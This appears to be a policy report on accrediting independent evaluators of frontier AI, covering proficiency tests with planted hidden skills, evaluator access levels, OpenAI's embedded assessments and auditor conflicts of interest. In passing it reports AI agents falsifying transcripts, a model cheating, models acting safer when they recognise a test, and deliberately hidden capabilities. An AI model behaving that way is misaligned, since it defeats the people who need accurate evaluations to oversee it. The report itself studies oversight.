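Planted skills are an imperfect test because a deliberately locked skill may be easier or harder to find than one that emerged in ordinary training, and evaluators might come to specialize in unlocking skills. The accreditor could also test evaluators on an older public model that many of them have already studied. It would know only the best score anyone has achieved on that model, so if an evaluator gets a higher score and can show how, the accreditor should raise the reference value instead of deducting marks.

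Evaluators will also try harder if they know they are being tested. With a developer's help, the accreditor could occasionally send them a test model and present it as an ordinary job.

### How many trials are enough?

Suppose an evaluator examines ten models with hidden skills and finds the skills in all ten. This could partly be luck. After n trials with no misses, the accreditor can rule out only miss rates above 1 − 0.05^(1/n) at 95% confidence, which is about 26% for ten trials. Ruling out miss rates above 5% takes 59 trials with no misses.

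Requiring a perfect record can fail good evaluators, though. An evaluator that misses only 1% of hidden skills has about a 45% chance of missing at least one in 59 trials. Allowing one or two misses makes the test fairer, but it then needs more trials to stay equally strict.

| Trials | Misses allowed | Chance of passing with a true miss rate of 5% | Chance of passing with a true miss rate of 1% |
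|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 60% | 90% |
| 59 | 0 | 5% | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 5% | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | 5% | 87% |

It would be impractical to make an evaluator complete 59 full evaluations before accrediting it. At 20 working days each, the minimum suggested in a voluntary standard for many independent evaluations, one team would need about four and a half years. Even at one day each, the evaluations would take 12 weeks.

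The accreditor could hide, say, six skills in each of ten models. But a team that uses the wrong technique on a model will probably miss all six, so the 60 results aren't independent. If the correlation between results from the same model is 0.2, they carry about as much information as 60 ÷ (1 + 5 × 0.2), or 30, independent trials. Finding all 60 skills would then rule out only miss rates above about 9.5%.

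Ten trials are still worth running, because they catch the worst evaluators. An evaluator that misses half of all hidden skills has a one in 1,000 chance of missing none in ten trials. An accreditor could use ten trials to grant provisional accreditation, then add blind trials each year and publish the running total with an upper limit on the true miss rate. Buyers would learn much more from "no misses in 10 trials; the true miss rate could be as high as 26%" than from "accredited".

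### Three accreditors at work

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to oversee the private firms that audit American public companies. The board registers firms, writes auditing standards, inspects completed audits and can fine firms or bar them. It inspects firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year and most others at least every three years.

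In FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, private assessors test a cloud company's security. A2LA, a laboratory accreditor, evaluates those assessors against ISO/IEC 17020 and extra federal requirements. A federal agency, not the assessor, decides whether to authorise the service.

Common Criteria is an international scheme for testing the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. In the United States, NVLAP accredits the laboratories, and a government office checks their work before certifying a product. A 2018 NIST bulletin added a points system for monitoring the laboratories' technical proficiency.

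| | PCAOB | FedRAMP | Common Criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the overseer judges quality | Inspects a selection of finished audits | Accredits assessors; agencies review their reports | Accredits laboratories; government staff check each evaluation |
| Results and problems | Serious deficiencies in 40% of inspected audits in 2022, 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024 | Uneven costs and repeated reviews | Certificates apply to exact versions, which may soon be outdated |
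| Time | Firms have 12 months to fix quality-control faults before the board makes them public | Often a year or more before reforms in 2025 | The US office aims for about six months per evaluation |
| Cost | A budget of about $385 million in 2024 | Estimates for one authorisation ran from tens of thousands of dollars to millions, according to a 2024 federal audit | Can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars per product |

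In the PCAOB's figures, a serious deficiency means that the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The accounts may still have been right, and the board partly chooses audits that look risky, so its figures don't describe all audits. But the audit firms already had licences, training and two decades of inspections. An accreditor that only examined applicants before accrediting them would have missed all of these deficiencies. If mature accounting firms do inadequate work that often, nobody should expect better from AI evaluators in their first few years.

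Common Criteria comes closest to accreditation against shared thresholds, because laboratories can test similar products against the same published requirements. But it is slow, which would be a serious problem for AI. If the length of attack that models can complete doubles every four months, it would nearly triple during a six-month evaluation of Heron.

FedRAMP separates the assessor's findings from the agency's decision whether to authorize a cloud service, and the same separation makes sense for frontier models. FedRAMP's experience suggests that agencies still duplicate work after assessors are accredited, because an agency that would be blamed for a breach wants to do its own review.

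An AI scheme should probably borrow the shared requirements of Common Criteria and the inspections of the PCAOB. Brundage and colleagues suggest having a separate auditor repeat the work with the same access, which is a stronger inspection than reading files. They also want published figures on how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. However, high agreement doesn't necessarily show competence. Two evaluators who each call 90% of models safe at random will still agree 82% of the time. Evaluators can also agree because they use the same weak method, which only a test with a known answer would reveal.

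### Who could do the job?

The accreditor would have few evaluators to supervise. Suppose five developers each release four important models a year and each model needs evaluations in three fields, making 60 evaluations. Repeating six of them at 80 working days each would take 480 days of staff time, and reviewing the files of the other 54 at five days each would take 270. Three or four full-time people could do that. They should review every file, because if three of the 60 evaluations were bad, a random check of six would have only a 28% chance of including any of them. Building and maintaining the test models would cost more, and the people who can do it are scarce.

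CAISI has the most relevant experience in the US government but little money. In 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million, less than 3% of the PCAOB's budget that year, for CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. That might well be enough to accredit a dozen evaluators, but not if the same staff must also test models and write standards. CAISI would also have to withstand disruptions like the stop-work order that Dean Ball described in June 2026.

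CAISI's predecessor had already tried sharing the work of testing with Scale AI, which sells data and testing to AI companies. Under the agreement Scale announced, the two would develop tests together, and Scale would then run them for any developer that volunteered. Scale argued that governments would otherwise have to build costly testing operations that couldn't meet demand. That may be true, but the announcement doesn't mention anyone checking how well Scale runs the tests.

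If CAISI wrote the standard, tested models itself and accredited other testers, it would be judging organisations that might disagree with it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu makes a similar objection to Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026. The order gives the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) a role both in setting classified standards for cyber capabilities and in deciding which models meet them, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess models while agencies keep the final decision. The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. That independence would also make them good places to build the models for proficiency tests.

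The quickest route may be within NIST, where NVLAP already accredits laboratories and CAISI could lend it technical assessors and test models. But NVLAP starts a programme only after someone requests one and demonstrates a need, and an open process then determines which tests it covers. Participation would be voluntary unless a law or a customer required it.

Private accreditation bodies such as A2LA could follow much the same procedure, but they would face the same shortage of assessors. California's Government Operations Agency, which will designate IVOs, has legal authority but would need outside help to judge whether an applicant can bring out a model's hidden skills. The agency could reasonably let NVLAP or A2LA examine applicants while keeping the final decision for itself.

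Brundage and colleagues prefer a new non-profit modelled on the PCAOB, an "auditor of auditors". The non-profit could revoke accreditation and fine auditors, and government would approve its standards. As a non-profit, it could pay more than the civil service, which matters because its staff could earn far more at the companies they indirectly oversee. To make capture harder, its board would include many people from outside the AI and auditing industries, and several governments could appoint and remove members.

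That is probably the best long-term design, but it needs legislation, and a body created by law can still be abolished. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and move its work to another regulator, though the provision didn't become law. For the first few years, NVLAP and CAISI together look more realistic. If Congress later creates a new body, that body would take over their records and test models.

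### Could countries accept each other's evaluators?

Developers would like to prove the same thing only once. Accreditors of ordinary laboratories allow this through mutual recognition, in which each accepts laboratories accredited by the others as if it had accredited them itself. More than 90 accreditors had joined ILAC's arrangement by 2015. An accreditor must let its peers examine its work before it can join. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026) took over from ILAC and its sister organisation on 1 January 2026 and launched its own arrangement. According to BIPM's *Global ACI*, the new body also covers providers of proficiency tests, so one specialist provider could test AI evaluators for several countries.

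Governments need to share the minimum test as well as recognize each other's evaluators. Recognition makes a British evaluator's results credible in California, but not necessarily relevant. If Britain tests whether a model can take over an undefended network and California wants to know whether it can take over a defended one, even a competent British report doesn't measure what California wants to know.

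Common Criteria also shows how far governments are likely to trust one another's evaluations. Its members used to accept one another's certificates up to the fourth of seven levels of scrutiny. Since 2014, they have generally accepted them only up to the second, unless the product was tested against jointly written requirements. Governments evidently doubted that deeper evaluations were comparable across countries. For AI, they might accept foreign results on automated cyber tests but insist on repeating work that involves classified biology.

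Evaluators could also apply to the most lenient accreditor. Peer examination helps prevent this, but testing all evaluators on the same models would help more. If evaluators from one country regularly miss skills that others find in those models, accreditors elsewhere will have a specific reason to stop recognising them.

### Would accreditation entrench weak methods?

Many researchers think the science of evaluation is too young for accreditation. An accreditor has to define good work, and evaluators will then follow that definition. Brundage and colleagues, who support accreditation, warn that standards could lock in immature practices and that companies could aim at a measure instead of the safety it is meant to represent. Existing evaluators would help write the rules and supply the assessors, and they might honestly believe their own methods are the right ones.

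CDT cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have defined them too narrowly to change what employers did. Auditors could comply with the law while missing much of what mattered.

The formal standards also change slowly. UKAS's *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition* gives inspection bodies three years to adapt to the 2026 revision. At a four-month doubling time, the length of task that models can complete would grow about 500-fold in that period. The slow pace matters less because ISO/IEC 17020 concerns how an inspector organises its work, and the tests can sit in a separate document that experts revise every few months.

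Accreditors also have a way to allow new methods. ISO/IEC 17011 defines a "flexible scope", under which an organisation may change its methods without fresh approval if the change falls within the competence the accreditor has confirmed. A cyber evaluator could then adopt a better way of eliciting a model's skills as soon as it is published.

An accreditor that checks whether evaluators use a certain prompting procedure will keep that procedure in use after better ones appear. Accreditation entrenches established methods and teams less when the accreditor instead gives evaluators a model with a hidden skill and scores what they find, because an unknown team with an unusual technique can then outscore a famous one. This is a strong reason to prioritize proficiency tests over document review, even though documents are much cheaper to check.

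The objection seems right for loss of control for now. Nobody can be sure what a competent test would find, so an accreditor could confirm that a team can detect sabotage planted in transcripts, but not that it can predict what a model will do after release. As with common thresholds, accreditors could start with cyber, then add parts of biology, and leave loss of control out of scope until somebody can say what a correct answer looks like.

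## How much access does an evaluator need?

An accreditor can confirm that an evaluator knows how to find a model's hidden skills, but the evaluator may still miss one if the developer only lets it type in questions. Training the model further might reveal the skill, but most evaluators don't get enough access to try.

### What each kind of access can show

| Access | What an evaluator can check | What stays out of reach |
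|---|---|---|
| Queries to the released model | Whether users can get dangerous help, and whether known tricks defeat the refusals | What the model can do without its safeguards |
| A version without safeguards | How much help someone would get after defeating the refusals | Skills that prompts fail to bring out |
| The model's written reasoning | Whether a bad answer looks like inability, refusal or deliberate failure | Reasoning that the model doesn't write down |
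| The weights, usually through a controlled connection | Whether further training brings out a skill, and what happens inside the model as it answers | Why the model behaves as it does, and whether the developer will release this version |
| Training information | Whether the developer trained on the test questions, removed biology texts or rewarded deception | Whether the records are complete |
| Staff and company records | How the company uses the model internally, what warnings staff raised and who can delay a release | Anything that nobody wrote down or will discuss |

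Charnock and colleagues sort access to the model itself into three kinds. With black-box access, evaluators send inputs and read outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning, and the developer may switch off the model's refusals. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it gives each possible next word. White-box access lets evaluators examine all of the model's internal calculations and train it further.

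Those probabilities are especially useful when a dangerous answer is rare. Suppose Heron, the invented model, gives the correct one-word answer to a dangerous question once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who sees only the answers needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, while one who sees the probabilities can read that 1-in-10,000 probability after a single attempt.

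Deeper access can benefit developers too. An evaluator with more time and background information can repeat a doubtful test, and is then less likely to call a harmless model dangerous. But evaluators often have little time. Charnock and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a lab that evaluates AI safety risks, each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

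### Access levels and the EU Code

The EU's Code of Practice tells signatories to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time, but doesn't specify what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, which they believe correspond to three phrases in the Code.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | When it might suit | Phrase in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
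| AL1 | Black-box access and minimal information | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box access and substantial information | A significant jump in capability | "The state of the art" |
| AL3 | White-box access and comprehensive information | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result | "More innovative" processes |

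The match with the Code is the researchers' interpretation, and they expect the Code's standards may change. The Code also lets "appropriate" mean any one of the three phrases, so a developer might argue that AL1 is enough even for a model far more capable than its predecessor.

Tying access to capability creates a circular problem, because an evaluator may need AL3 access to discover that a model is a step change. A standard could avoid this by starting every new frontier model at AL2. The evaluator would move to AL3 if early benchmark scores jumped or the first results came close to a threshold.

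### How far can others rely on the conclusion?

Charnock's levels describe what an evaluator receives, while the AI Assurance Levels (AALs) proposed by Brundage and colleagues measure how much confidence an audit can support.

At AAL-1, an auditor examines one system for a limited time and relies heavily on information from the company. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. AAL-2 requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements, and it covers risks from the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon.

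An AAL-3 auditor would take still less on trust. At AAL-4, the auditor would verify continuously and could rule out any significant deception by the company. Neither level is feasible yet, for technical and organisational reasons. Depending on the level, auditors might need to interview staff and see the model's internals, its training process, how the company divides its computing power, and who made which decisions.

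Deep access doesn't guarantee high assurance. An evaluator could spend a month studying a model's weights and still have to rely on the developer's word that customers will get the same model.

### One claim at successive levels

Suppose a developer claims that its model, Heron, gives people with basic scientific training no meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. An evaluator with access to only the released version asks for help in hundreds of ways, and Heron always refuses. The evaluator can report that these attempts failed, but a more skilful user might succeed.

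At AL1, the developer supplies a version of Heron that doesn't refuse requests. It solves 40% of a set of problems about failed laboratory experiments, below the 60% at which the standard requires a closer look. Nothing in its written reasoning suggests that it is holding back. The evaluator can now say that Heron seems unable to give much help, if the prompts brought out its best performance.

At AL2, the evaluator also sees the developer's own tests and finds that most of the questions test general microbiology. The Frontier Model Forum advises reviewers to look for this fault. The evaluator writes harder questions about the practical steps where novices fail. The probabilities show that Heron often ranks the correct answer a close second, so better elicitation might raise its score.

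At AL3, the evaluator trains Heron further on harmless laboratory work, and its score rises to 70%. The training records help explain why. Heron probably had the skill already if the developer had trained it to do badly on such problems, but it may have learned something new if the developer had removed laboratory manuals from the training data. Either way, a thief with the weights could train Heron the same way, so the claim no longer holds for a stolen copy.

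Suppose the score had stayed at 40%. At AAL-1, an auditor could support a narrow conclusion about this version of Heron if the developer supplied the right model and accurate information. At AAL-2, the auditor might learn from interviews and records that staff already use a more capable model that doesn't refuse requests. The conclusion about Heron would still be correct, but it would offer little reassurance about the company.

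An AAL-4 auditor would have to rule out a secret model or a swapped version, perhaps by accounting for all the company's computing power. Even that wouldn't show whether a score on written problems predicts what a novice can do in a laboratory.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

The embedded evaluators that Anthropic announced in September 2026 come from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. They will test Anthropic's safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. According to CNBC (2026), Anthropic was also in talks with METR and other non-profits, which planned to pilot "elements" of embedded evaluation with their own money. METR's role at Anthropic was therefore not yet confirmed in October. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings.

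### OpenAI's four agreements

On 22 September, OpenAI said it wants outsiders to examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that the company adequately manages the risks of an activity (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Assessors would check whether the evidence holds up, whether staff followed the conditions in the safety case, and whether training rewards deception.

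The table combines the description in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, with the assessors' own.

| Assessor | Task | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Judge whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff |
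| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | Review OpenAI's internal tests for deception and manipulation | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | Study models' internal workings to monitor and improve training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

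OpenAI says it has signed agreements with all four, but some of the work is less settled than that suggests. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as having only "preliminarily agreed" to a second METR assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring. Mother Jones reports that, according to a footnote in the announcement, METR's first assessment will be narrower than METR proposed in October. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but it is weak evidence for anyone outside the company.

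The access also falls short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can request more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, says they get the tools and models that matter most for testing safety claims.

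Publication terms vary too. Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of trade secrets and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The July attack on Hugging Face mainly involved an unreleased research model, so the public might never learn what Transluce found in a similar model. The full report does go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

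Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been off for a week, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or other evidence, such as system logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the statement, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove evidence because it is confidential, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

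### The AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions

Two months before OpenAI's announcement, on 18 September, more than 100 researchers and practitioners signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The letter sets five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent of the developer, control what they write, and disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest. No payment depends on their findings.
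2. Each developer embeds several organisations with different expertise and lets them publish their disagreements.
3. Evaluators disclose their methods, findings and access. They can speak directly to the board, and the developer can only request redactions for a limited time and for specific reasons, such as security or privacy.
4. Developers can't retaliate with lawsuits or cut off an evaluator's funding because of an unflattering conclusion.
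5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties. They can speak privately to relevant staff.

OpenAI's pilots meet parts of this list. The company chose several organisations, and Transluce is taking no payment from it and can raise disputes with the board committee. The biggest gaps are in access and publication. The right to request redaction of any "non-public information" covers nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees, which is far more than the letter allows.

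Several signatories work for evaluators that would benefit from these conditions, and the forum's chair, Conrad Stosz, is head of governance at Transluce. These ties are a reason to check the conditions against experience. OpenAI's pilots already show why the rules on redaction matter.

The forum also publishes AEF-1, a voluntary standard that some evaluators already use. It requires "sufficient technical access" for the characteristics an evaluator is testing, but what counts as sufficient is largely open to argument. So far, the standard has probably been most useful for disclosure. Transluce will use it to record the conditions of its pilot, so readers can see what the evaluators lacked.

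### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Korbak believes OpenAI dismissed him instead for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

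Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

OpenAI gives a different account in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It says an investigation found that all three had violated clear policies on sensitive information, that the breach of trust went beyond what they had disclosed in their open letter, and that they were not fired for raising safety concerns. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reported an allegation that they had shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went further than that.

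The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, but the company named METR as an assessor five weeks later. Even if the dismissals were justified, they could make other employees less willing to speak frankly. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to talk and worried that the company would search their phones.

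A written list of what staff may share with an evaluator would protect employees who stayed within it and let a developer show exactly which rule someone had broken. Staff would also need a way to speak to evaluators without their managers knowing.

### Does more access give better evidence?

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states the main objection in its title and considers how to make the results of outside access useful.

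In METR's investigation at OpenAI, the three investigators had access to more records than they could properly examine. OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later invited them back, for a total of six. Reading the agents' 70,000 messages and files at one minute each would have taken nearly 1,170 hours, but three people working eight-hour days had 144 hours on site. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the material, although they acknowledged that these had much worse judgement than human researchers. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

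Without that access, though, METR could not have discovered that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts.

Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need white-box access because some models can recognise a test and behave more safely during it. That seems right, but looking inside a model helps only if the evaluator can interpret what it finds. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, told NPR that results have more sources of variation when evaluators test a whole system instead of a model, and more still when they test several interacting agents. An evaluator with full access may therefore have more to explain without having better methods for explaining it.

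More access gives better evidence when it lets an evaluator rule out another explanation for a result, as the training records did for Heron. An evaluator should name that explanation when it asks for access, and later report whether the access was enough to confirm it or rule it out. If a developer announces only that an evaluator had "deep access", the public does not learn what the evaluator tested.

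### What could a standard guarantee?

Accreditation rules apply to evaluators, so they can't by themselves force a developer to open its systems. But an accreditor could bar accredited evaluators from issuing a full verdict if their access fell below a minimum. A developer that needed a full verdict from an accredited evaluator would then have to grant at least that much access.

For a new frontier model, the minimum access could include a version that does not refuse requests, its unedited written reasoning, the probabilities of its answers and the developer's own test results. If the model is close to an upper threshold, evaluators should also be able to train it further through a controlled connection, which limits the risk of the weights being stolen. The developer would have to prove that the tested weights match those it releases.

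The standard could guarantee evaluators 20 business days with a new model and less with a minor update. This period would start once the evaluator's access works, so that setup delays don't shorten the evaluation. The developer should also keep the tested version available for a year so that another evaluator can repeat the work.

Before publication, the developer could have ten business days to correct factual errors and request redactions for security, privacy or genuine trade secrets, and the accreditor would settle disputes. OpenAI's September principles give developers time to fix problems before publication. A delay makes sense for the details of a working attack, which the evaluator could withhold for up to 90 days, but it makes less sense for the verdict. The evaluator should always be free to publish the verdict, the access it had and any request the developer refused, even if the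 developer only uses the model internally.

Access to staff is harder to standardise, partly because people have a right to some privacy at work. The evaluator could choose whom to interview, and the developer would have to give the accreditor written reasons for objecting to any particular person.

"Employee-like access" is too vague for a standard, because it could mean a receptionist's access or a senior researcher's. In October, METR made the more precise proposal that evaluators have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. For an embedded evaluation, the standard could require the developer to name such an employee, and the accreditor could compare that person's account permissions with the evaluator's.

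## Can an evaluator paid by the developer be independent?

An evaluator with excellent access may still go easy on the company that pays its fee. Illinois has accepted that risk in its audit law, which will have large developers commission their own auditors and publish summaries of the results, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The best evidence on such arrangements comes from India, where factories that chose and paid their own pollution auditors often received false reports.

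### Conflicts beyond the fee

The fee for one evaluation puts less pressure on an evaluator than the hope of being hired again. Suppose an evaluator of Heron, the invented model, earns $2 million a year, $1.2 million of it from Heron's developer. If it lost that client over a harsh report, it would probably have to dismiss half its staff. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor has to wonder, "Is my business going to dry up?" An accreditor could cap the share of an evaluator's income that comes from one developer, but the cap can't be very low. If only five developers buy evaluations, at least one must supply 20% or more of an evaluator's fees.

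Refusing developers' fees removes only part of an evaluator's dependence on them. METR takes no money from AI companies, even for its investigation at OpenAI, and it rejects donations that frontier developers' employees make or direct. But it uses a lot of free tokens from developers, and it can examine only what they let it see. METR's *Featured Research* lists six partnerships between late October 2025 and August 2026, four of which concerned Anthropic alone. For a report on risks at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR (2026) let the companies approve which non-public evidence it disclosed, but gave them no editorial control. An evaluator that embarrasses a developer may not get access again. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, concedes that the organisation is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

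An evaluator's staff may also own shares in the developer they are testing. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that some staff may come from AI companies and usually can't sell their shares for some time. A tester who still owns $3 million of shares in Heron's developer would lose $300,000 if a bad report cut their value by a tenth. The evaluator can keep that person off the job, but if the tester is one of three biologists on the team, it would lose a third of its biology expertise. Investors in the evaluator can have the same conflict, so an accreditor should ask whether its owners also hold shares in the developers it tests.

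Staff may also hope to work for the developer later. California dropped a 12-month ban on such moves from AB 1405. The ban would help, but it would also make it harder for evaluators to recruit, and Barnes says METR already struggles to compete with AI companies' pay.

Any of these conflicts can bias an evaluation without anyone lying. An evaluator decides how long to search for a model's hidden capabilities, and one that wants to keep its client might stop a day early and believe it had done enough.

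### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, ordered yearly audits of plants with a high potential to pollute. The plants in the experiment hired and paid private auditors, who were supposed to measure pollution on three visits a year and report to the state regulator.

Gujarat already had something like accreditation. Audit teams needed relevant science and engineering degrees and had to be recertified every two years. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row and could lose its certification for a false report. Yet regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the audits were unreliable. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the experiment, cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants paid 24,000 on average and could get a report for as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors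 can't have taken all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They randomly placed about half of 473 plants in it for 2009 and 2010, and left the rest in the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
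- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover an honest audit and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

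Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked plants in the old system. Their auditors had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the back-check readings were over it. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings were also just below the limit. The table shows the share of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit.

| | Auditors' readings | Back-checks |
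|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The remaining gap between 39% and 14% suggests that some false reporting continued.

Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, 15 of them in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings across the two systems and found that they were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the new system. The firms evidently knew how to measure pollution all along, so an accreditor that examined only their competence would have missed the problem.

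The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). For one common measure of water pollution, a change of that size is about 43 milligrams per litre, against a legal limit of 30. This result is less secure than the one on false reports. The fall was mostly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate dropped to between 0.11 and 0.14.

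The plants that polluted most had the most to lose from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report to the study's funder, gives preliminary results from a parallel trial that doubled government inspections from two to four a year. Inspectors cited more violations, but pollution did not fall significantly.

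It is unclear which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to receive bonuses for accuracy, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but they began at the same time for every plant in the new system. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Auditors could accept a higher fee and still invent the readings if there were no back-checks, and they would still gain from a reputation for leniency if they weren't assigned at random.

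The regulator was convinced. It issued new guidelines in 2015 that require random assignment, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

### What would carry over to AI?

The fixed fee from a central pool would be the easiest part to copy. The accreditor could set it to cover the staff time and computing needed for the minimum evaluation. Where developers still pay directly, an accreditor should treat an unusually low price as a warning, since low prices were an early sign of trouble in Gujarat.

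Random assignment would need some changes for AI, because an evaluator may need weeks to learn a developer's systems, while a pollution auditor can start work at a new plant in a day. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in complex fields such as finance. An accreditor might assign a biology evaluator to Heron's developer for three years and then assign a different one. If only three groups were qualified, the developer could guess which might come next, but it still couldn't reward a lenient group by choosing it again.

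Back-checks are the hardest part of the Gujarat scheme to apply to AI evaluation. In Gujarat, a college repeated the auditor's measurement at the same pipe with the same equipment, and its result was accurate enough to judge the auditor. Repeating an AI evaluation could cost as much as the original. With 60 evaluations a year, repeating 20% of them would take between four and five full-time people. That is affordable, but the second evaluation may be as wrong as the first.

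An AI evaluation can be back-checked much later because a saved model doesn't change, whereas a factory's pollution changes from day to day and has to be back-checked quickly. A better evaluator could re-examine the model a year later with methods that didn't exist at the time of the first evaluation. This would be too late to stop a bad release, but it would show which evaluators had missed something.

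Paying evaluators for accuracy would be risky when the correct answer is unknown. A bonus for agreeing with a second evaluator would encourage both to use the most common method, and a bonus for finding dangerous capabilities would encourage false alarms. An accreditor could pay bonuses for accurate results on test models with planted skills, because it would know which skills those models have.

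The size of the effect probably won't transfer either. Gujarat's auditors often invented numbers, and nobody has shown that AI evaluators do anything similar. METR, for example, published an account of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, though OpenAI presumably didn't welcome it. A reform that cut false reports by 80% in a largely corrupt market might achieve much less among evaluators whose usual fault is stopping too early.

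### Enron and PIP

The Enron scandal shows why better payment rules aren't enough. Koivula and Tlaie describe how Arthur Andersen, the energy company's auditor, also earned millions of dollars from Enron in consulting fees. Andersen ignored signs of fraud, and Enron's collapse in 2001 wiped out thousands of jobs and pensions.

After Enron's collapse, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the PCAOB and restricted the other services that auditors could sell to audit clients. Three former heads of the US financial regulator also wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Duflo and colleagues note that Congress did not adopt the idea. Companies still choose and pay their auditors.

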